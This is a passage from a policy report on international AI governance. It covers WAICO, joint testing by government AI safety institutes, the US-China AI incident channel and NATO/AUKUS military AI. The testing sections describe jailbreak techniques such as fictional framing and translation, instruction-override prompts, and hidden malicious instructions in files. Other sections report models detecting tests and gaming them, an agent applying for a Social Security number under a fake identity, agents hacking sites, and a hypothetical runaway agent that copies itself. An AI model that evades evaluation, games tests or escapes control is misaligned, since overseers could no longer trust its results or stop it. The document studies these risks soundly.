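Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into classes. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A member can leave after giving at least a year's notice, but still owes any unpaid contributions.

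Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that WAICO operates outside the UN system. In its agreement, however, WAICO promises to support the UN's work on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, so its account emphasises approval of WAICO.

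Outside experts disagree about what WAICO is for. CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, collected some of their views in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes WAICO as a way to make China's state-centred approach to AI seem normal. Caster argues that it could succeed without replacing other bodies, because its members could promote the same approach elsewhere. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a rule-making body, because on present evidence it mostly brings together AI projects that China already runs with individual developing countries. Chinese norms might then spread through the models and infrastructure that members adopt, without any formal rules.

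Blablová's interpretation fits the evidence better so far. Xi has promised AI training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI, but WAICO has not yet issued a standard to assess. Blablová suggests that WAICO could still improve safety by encouraging more rigorous tests, and cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

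### Comparing the three routes

| | Council of Europe treaty | UN panel and dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Council members, the EU and 11 other states that joined the negotiations; others by invitation once it is in force | All UN members | Any state, with the Council's approval |
| Status in late 2026 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Operating | 37 signatories, no reported ratifications |
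| What would bind | Duties to protect rights, manage risks and provide remedies | Nothing | Duties of membership, such as annual contributions |
| What it leaves out | Defence, most research on unreleased systems and, if a party wishes, national security | Military AI and binding rules | Military AI and specific safety rules |

The treaty requires the most of its members and is the hardest to join. A state that took no part in the negotiations cannot join until the treaty is in force, and then only if every existing party agrees to invite it. China, India, Brazil and all African states are therefore currently unable to join. An African government that wants a formal role in AI governance can attend the UN Dialogue or join WAICO, but only WAICO also offers training and access to technology. Governments may therefore sign the Shanghai agreement as much because they lack alternatives as because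 they share China's views.

States can join more than one of these arrangements. Georgia is the only state to have signed both the Council of Europe treaty and the WAICO agreement. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe and could sign its treaty, but has signed only the WAICO agreement. The United States and China are both UN members, but of the other two agreements, the United States has signed only the Council of Europe treaty and China only the WAICO agreement.

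All three routes leave out military AI, though separate UN talks on autonomous weapons cover part of that gap. None of the three would stop a company from training a more dangerous model. The Council of Europe treaty comes closest, because a party could use the treaty's duties on risk to justify strict national laws, but each party would have to decide for itself whether to regulate models before release.

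## Joint testing by government AI safety institutes

To find out how dangerous a model is before its release, governments rely mostly on AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Declaration. Institutes from nine countries and the EU have since formed a network and run three joint testing exercises. These exercises produced findings about the models and also showed how difficult it is to measure them.

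An institute's testers give a model questions and tasks, score the results and look for ways around its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to break into a bank's network, for example, they may present the request as part of a novel or translate it into another language. They can then tell the developer about any weakness in time to fix it. Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

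### Powers, staff and access

Governments agreed in Seoul in 2024 that their institutes would promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but each decides for itself what that means, according to *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison by the think tank CFG. The institutes also differ in whether they can examine a model without the developer's permission.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, cannot compel companies to cooperate. It relies on the goodwill of companies, including Google DeepMind, with which it has a research agreement. Its main strength is its technical staff, whom it has recruited despite paying less than private firms. They wrote Inspect, a free testing program that several other national institutes use.

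The American institute is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, and also depends on voluntary agreements. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). It can draw on the rest of the government through a taskforce on national security risks, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

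The EU's AI Office is the clearest exception. It is part of the European Commission, which can use the AI Act to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines.

Canada's institute is part of the industry department and has a budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Japan's is in a government information technology agency, South Korea's in a state electronics research institute and Singapore's at a university. All four are mainly research and testing bodies. Singapore has had the largest role in the joint exercises, and the others have supplied native speakers and run their own experiments.

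### What changed with the names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or free speech. Its research remains somewhat broader than the new name suggests. For example, it has published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

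The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name follows President Trump's order that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

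A change in who supervises the centre may matter more. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently had the centre's officials report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the centre's independence. Closer contact could give test results more influence on policy but also make staff reluctant to publish results that the White House dislikes.

### The international network

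The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members planned to share research and develop common ways of testing models.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, as Hersey and Yoo report in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (2025). It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The UK government described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. This narrower focus may have made membership easier for an American administration that rejects global governance of AI.

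The network still had all ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, which members do not have to follow, covers how independent testers should choose a test, record their settings, find errors and draw out a model's full ability.

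China does not belong to the institutes' network, and neither does the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the institutes. Members can still test Chinese models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. These tests do not require Chinese consent, but they cannot cover models that Chinese companies have not released. China also does not help choose the methods, so it has less reason to accept the results.

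### Why laboratories get different scores

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Second, results in June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| Third, results in July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models, one open and one closed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
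| Third, results in July 2025: hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 security puzzles | UK, EU and Australia |

The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the other two, although the hacking tests used some American code.

In the first exercise, three institutes gave Meta's Llama model the same school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a public test. All three showed it eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore at first recorded 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

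The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap in scores to different limits on answer length and to the software that extracts the final answer from the text. A model that hits the limit while still reasoning gets no credit for a problem it was about to solve. Software that looks for the answer in the wrong place can also mark a correct solution as wrong. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

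The gap was wider on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. The United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. This time the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined its detailed instructions to get the best result. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore also supplied four examples.

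The test uses a measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. If the correct answer is "Treaty of Rome" and the model writes "1957 Treaty of Rome", its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.86. If the tester had told it to give only the treaty's name, it could have scored 1 without understanding the text any better.

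If a safety agreement required extra safeguards for every model that scored above 80 on such a test, Llama would have needed them according to the American team's result but not according to the other two teams' results. An agreement would therefore need to specify the prompt and the scoring method as well as the threshold. For dangerous abilities, a score from carefully refined prompts is usually more informative, because a determined attacker would refine prompts too.

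### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and native speakers at the institutes judged the responses.

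On average, the judges found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English. They were weakest against attempts to override instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. The testers ran most languages only once and had few judges for each, so small differences between languages mean little.

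The institutes also had a third AI model judge the responses, a common way to save time. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A laboratory that relied only on the AI judge would have rated the tested model as safer than the human judges did. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model gave practical advice along with some warnings. The AI judge accepted the response because of the warnings, but the human judge rejected it because the advice still helped the user invade someone's privacy.

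Translation caused a less obvious problem, because whether a response was harmful could depend on the country. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canadian evaluators, who judged the Cantonese responses, pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Testers gave them simulated tools, such as email and banking programs, and three kinds of task. The first kind was openly criminal. The second was harmless but involved a file or web page with hidden malicious instructions. The third was also harmless but easy to complete in an unsafe way. For example, an agent might have to publish a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

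*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The highest pass rates were below the lowest in the previous exercise, which suggests that safeguards built for conversation work less well for agents.

The scores exaggerate the danger, however, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent could therefore get a low safety score without doing any harm, so Seah and colleagues recommend separate scores for each kind of task.

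AI judges were also less reliable with agents. One judge disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for more details. Humans counted this as a failure, but AI judges sometimes counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

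In the hacking tests, institutes changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped. The choice of test mattered most, since both models did much worse on one set of puzzles than on the other. But prompts had made a large difference in the first exercise's reading test, so testers cannot assume that a setting with little effect in one test will have little effect in another.

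Chance also had a large effect on the results. The testers gave each agent ten attempts at every puzzle. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others. A laboratory that allowed only one attempt could have recorded either success or failure on more than half of the set. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is a practical minimum for future tests.

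### The International AI Safety Report

The joint exercises cover a handful of models, while the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, reviews the wider research. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and the British institute provides its secretariat. Participating governments nominate an advisory panel, but the independent experts who write the report decide its content. The report can therefore give governments shared evidence without requiring them to agree on policy.

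More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. They concluded that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", as quoted in *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, a news article on the report. One reason is that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that behaves safely only when it detects a test would pass but could still be dangerous after release. Models also exploit loopholes in tests, which can raise their scores without real improvement.

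In the third joint exercise, agents sometimes showed signs of recognizing that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. In the English tests, testers noticed such signs at least twice in one model and five times in the other. That is a small share of the 156 tasks, and unrealistic tools explain many of the cases, but both models are now well over a year old.

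Singapore's institute has responded with advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic environments instead of testing models alone. Better simulations should make it harder for models to detect that they are being tested, though more capable models may also get better at detecting tests.

### Limits of the institutes

Institutes without legal powers can lose access to models quickly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes one explanation, "because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

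The US administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. But developers can also decide on their own not to submit models. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

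Some of the British institute's work does not depend on early access. It can test open models without permission, and in October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training, according to Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to also help build a British industry of independent testers. Britain would still need a new law before the institute could examine a closed model that a company refuses to share.

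A bad test result rarely creates a legal duty. Outside the EU, the developer usually decides whether to delay a release. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not know what would happen if a model did badly. The second and third joint exercises could not trigger action against a particular model, because their reports do not show which model received which score.

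The institutes reply that their work should inform decisions and that the joint exercises were meant to improve methods. France's institute advises testers to first identify who will use a result and which findings would change what that person does next. Canada's institute recommends openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. Following this advice would make results more useful, but developers would still be free to ignore the results.

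Security testing can also leave less time and money for other safety tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American framework concentrates on hacking. Security overlaps with other safety concerns. The White House completed the framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, and an agent that can break into computers is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it escapes its operator's control. But a test of hacking ability cannot show whether an agent would hack without being asked. The network has said that its next guidance will give agents particular attention, which could help if members study how agents behave as well as what they can do.

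## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China is outside the institutes' network, so the two countries that build most of the leading models need another way to discuss the dangers of those models. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up an incident channel, a line of communication for dangerous events involving AI. Neither arrangement is a treaty. Each government announced them in its own statement, and neither government has published rules for using the channel.

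### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. The statement is not legally binding and covers only that decision. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

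The two countries agreed to a new round of AI safety talks when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They did so even though, before the visit, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

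Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. By the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the two governments had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

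Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year, and they expect to hold a fourth in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The September texts

The White House and China's State Council published separate English texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the passages on AI from both. The passages are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording together.

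| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
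| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence". Neither the Chinese text nor *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from China's state news agency, Xinhua, uses the term, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still spoke of an "artificial intelligence" dialogue on 28 September. China may have accepted the term only for American documents, or the White House may have overstated the agreement.

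The two texts probably cover the same systems, because the White House uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. But researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude the models that cause incidents today, so a written definition would clarify which systems are covered.

The other differences are smaller. "Established" suggests that the dialogue already exists, while agreeing on its "establishment" could leave work to do. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October. Both texts describe the channel as still to be set up. By 10 November, Bessent was still saying that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to the account of his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

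### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

No joint written text on AI followed the Shenzhen meeting, and the two sides' spoken accounts differ. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, so the phrase is weak evidence of a new commitment.

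Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then described the agreement as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

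These are two different rules. If a commander launches an operation and an armed drone then picks its own targets, that meets the second rule but not the first. "Involved" is weaker than the "control" of the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because a person who only watches a screen could count as involved. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one but much less certain, because both governments put the Lima one in writing.

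It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a brief item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, and either government could count that as the exchange. But no public report confirms that officials held the separate session they would have needed to settle how the channel works.

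### How an incident channel works

Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent, which copies itself onto rented servers abroad and starts breaking into American hospital networks. American defenders would see an attack coming from China. A prompt warning could help them stop the agent and persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered the attack. The two governments would need to have agreed on several things in advance for that warning to arrive.

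The White House fact sheet does not define an "incident", as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). These examples indicate the severity he has in mind, but they do not set a threshold for what counts as an incident.

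A case from the summer of 2026 shows why it is hard to define a reportable incident. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. If an incident means harm to the other country, the United States would have had no clear reason to tell China. If it means losing control of a capable agent, the case would probably qualify, because the next target could have been Chinese. A low threshold would produce many embarrassing reports about a country's own companies, but a high one could delay a warning until the damage was done.

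The AI company involved will usually know about an incident first. It must tell its own government, which must then decide whether to warn the other one, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules as much as on diplomacy. The other government needs someone on duty who can understand the message and alert the right officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel.

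The negotiators, Bessent and He, also handle tariffs, which gives the dialogue access to both leaders but exposes it to trade disputes. A finance ministry is also an unusual place to send an urgent report about malicious code. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an AI agent disabled a military satellite, officials would need to know which of the two channels to use.

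A useful first message about an AI incident could be short, covering what the system is doing, how to recognise it, which networks are at risk and whether the sender can still shut it down. The sender could leave out the model's design and training methods. Even so, it would have two reasons to say little or wait. Describing a previously unknown software flaw would let the other side exploit it until the sender had repaired its own systems, and any warning shows how capable the sender's models have become.

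An incident channel can fail because one side refuses to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. A technical line would not have helped, because the refusal was political.

An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring the receiver to confirm every message within a fixed time, even if it has no substantive reply. It could name a second contact and let the sender warn the other country's network defenders directly if the deadline passed. Regular drills would show whether people respond. The two governments have announced none of these measures, and EconoTimes found no public account of what should happen after an alert.

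### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That hotline was actually a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In a memorandum signed on 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, keep it working continuously and deliver messages promptly to the head of government. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think.

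The link proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were going to attack Egypt.

The hotline's history offers some support for opening a channel before every detail is settled. The 1963 memorandum did not list events that required a message. The two governments first promised in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war.

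The comparison fails for AI in several ways. Johnson knew where the aircraft were going because he commanded the forces that sent them, but an American president might learn of a runaway model from a company or from the model's victims, and might not know what it would do next. The hotline also depended on leaders having time to write, translate and reply, whereas software can spread to thousands of machines in minutes. Finally, a leader's assurance could resolve much of the danger in 1967 because the danger lay in a misunderstanding, but engineers would still have to stop a runaway agent even if the leaders understood each other.

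### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Incidents at Sea Agreement covers conduct as well as communication. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. The agreement, which took effect when it was signed on 25 May 1972, required commanders to keep well clear of the other side's ships, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at them. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

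The agreement did not limit weapons or require either navy to reveal its plans. Each side benefited immediately if the other complied, since neither wanted to lose a ship by accident. Naval officers ran the reviews and could discuss a particular collision without having to discuss every other dispute between the two countries. An AI version might have technical staff review past incidents every few months and agree on a few prohibited acts, such as testing hacking agents on the other country's hospitals.

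But checking compliance would be much harder for AI than it was at sea. A captain could see and photograph a dangerous manoeuvre, and the other ship's flag showed which country it belonged to. An AI agent may run on rented servers in a third country, and investigators may need weeks to find out who released it. Dangerous behaviour can also begin inside a laboratory, where the other side can't see it. The two navies could give orders to every ship involved, whereas private companies run most frontier models. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

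### A foundation or a gesture?

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before a crisis forces them to. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". According to Chow, former American officials think the talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, which may help keep both countries talking.

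Besides the channel, Bessent also said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would come closest to a foundation for safety rules, since common tests would give the two governments a shared way to describe a dangerous model.

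Sceptics can cite the American government's own statements. On the first full day of Xi's visit, Trump wrote of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described the September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

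Events around the Shenzhen meeting support the sceptics' description of the rivalry. Three days before it, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman criticised "closed and exclusive" small circles, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Even while praising the military understanding, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

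This is a strong reason not to expect the dialogue to slow the race, but a weaker argument against the channel, because a hotline is most useful between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the hotline set up by their 1963 memorandum, even though the number of Soviet nuclear warheads grew several times larger over the next twenty years.

The history is weaker evidence that safety rules will follow, because leaders who wanted better relations pursued small and large agreements together, and the small ones may not have caused the large ones. The hotline came two months before a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement came one day before the first treaty limiting missile defences. The United States and China have started with alerts, which require the least commitment from them. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed almost the reverse order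 to the UN Security Council. He wanted governments to begin with rules that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then find ways to check compliance, and only then build a global alert system.

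## Military alliances and rules on military AI

Allies share military AI tools such as targeting software because forces that fight together need common data and have to trust each other's systems. The United States and China would not share such software with each other, though they may warn each other about a runaway AI agent. NATO has taken on the work of sharing these tools without changing its founding treaty. AUKUS, a partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has done the same without replacing its members' older defence treaties. Governments have had much less success in trying to agree on rules for military AI that would also cover their rivals.

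### NATO's principles and shared systems

The North Atlantic Treaty does not regulate particular weapons, so NATO's members can adopt policies on AI without amending it. Defence ministers endorsed a first AI strategy in October 2021, and leaders endorsed a revised version in July 2024. Both are political commitments.

In the 2021 strategy, NATO set out six principles for AI that the alliance or its members develop or consider deploying:

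- Lawfulness: use must comply with national and international law.
- Responsibility: a human must be clearly accountable.
- Traceability: people must be able to understand and review how a system works.
- Reliability: a system needs a well-defined use, and testing must continue throughout its life.
- Governability: operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.
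- Bias mitigation: developers must take steps to reduce unintended bias.

Each ally can certify its systems through its own procedures, NATO's, or both, so a government can largely decide for itself that its software is reliable. In October 2022, NATO set up a review board to put the principles into practice, and the board began work on a certification standard in February 2023. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, an overview updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of that work but no finished standard.

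NATO's revised strategy aims for "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance". This is harder than connecting radios because the outputs of different AI systems may not be comparable. Suppose a Dutch system and an Italian one both report an enemy tank with 80% confidence. The Dutch figure may mean that the system is right eight times out of ten, while the Italian one may be an internal score that nobody has checked against real results. A commander who combined the two reports would then be misled. Common tests would help, but the government institutes that first tested Llama together got different scores for the same model until they aligned their methods.

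NATO is also trying to adopt new technology quickly. In 2025 its leaders endorsed a plan to bring such technology into their armed forces within 24 months. The plan includes NATO approval standards, which could save each ally from repeating the same tests, but the deadline puts pressure on testers.

NATO buys some systems for itself. In March 2025 its communications agency (NCIA) acquired the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, for use by the command that runs NATO's operations. Maven brings together intelligence, helps staff find targets and supports planning. NATO completed the purchase six months after stating the requirement, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO is also setting up a marketplace where members can buy counter-drone systems that it has tested for compatibility.

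Agreement on NATO's principles has weakened. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, argues that competition with China has led the United States to set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. A presidential memorandum now calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Faster adoption does not in itself breach NATO's principles, but European governments had assumed that the weapons they bought from the United States would follow those principles, and they now have more reason to check whether they do.

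### AUKUS and American arms-export licences

AUKUS, announced in September 2021, will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines under its first pillar. Its second pillar covers advanced technology, including AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology and hypersonic missiles. The partnership has no mutual defence pledge of its own.

The three countries have already shared AI models under the second pillar. In a 2023 trial in Britain, their drones searched together for military targets. Engineers retrained the models while the drones were flying and exchanged them between countries. The countries later said they would use common algorithms on their P-8A patrol aircraft to process sound from buoys that listen for submarines.

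American law made this kind of work slow. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a company normally needs a licence to send military equipment, software or technical data abroad, even to a close ally. Showing a controlled design to a foreign engineer can count as an export. Officials approve transfers one at a time, which is poorly suited to a project that changes its code every week.

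Congress allowed an exemption for Australia and Britain on condition that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The State Department confirmed in August 2024 that they were, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. It covers transfers between approved organisations within the three countries, except for technologies on an excluded list. Classified material still requires security clearances.

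Australia had to tighten its law in return. Sharing some controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside Australia can now require a permit, with exceptions for citizens of Britain, the United States and certain other countries. An Australian laboratory may therefore find it easier to work with an American partner but harder to employ a researcher from a country outside the exceptions.

### What two allies need to share

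Suppose the American army has a tool that finds military vehicles in drone footage and sends likely targets to an officer for a decision. Britain wants to use it in a joint operation.

British engineers and officers first need security clearances that the United States recognises, and their offices and computers need approval to hold secret material. The legal barrier is secrecy law, which the two governments overcome with a security agreement. An engineer who is also a citizen of a third country may need separate permission.

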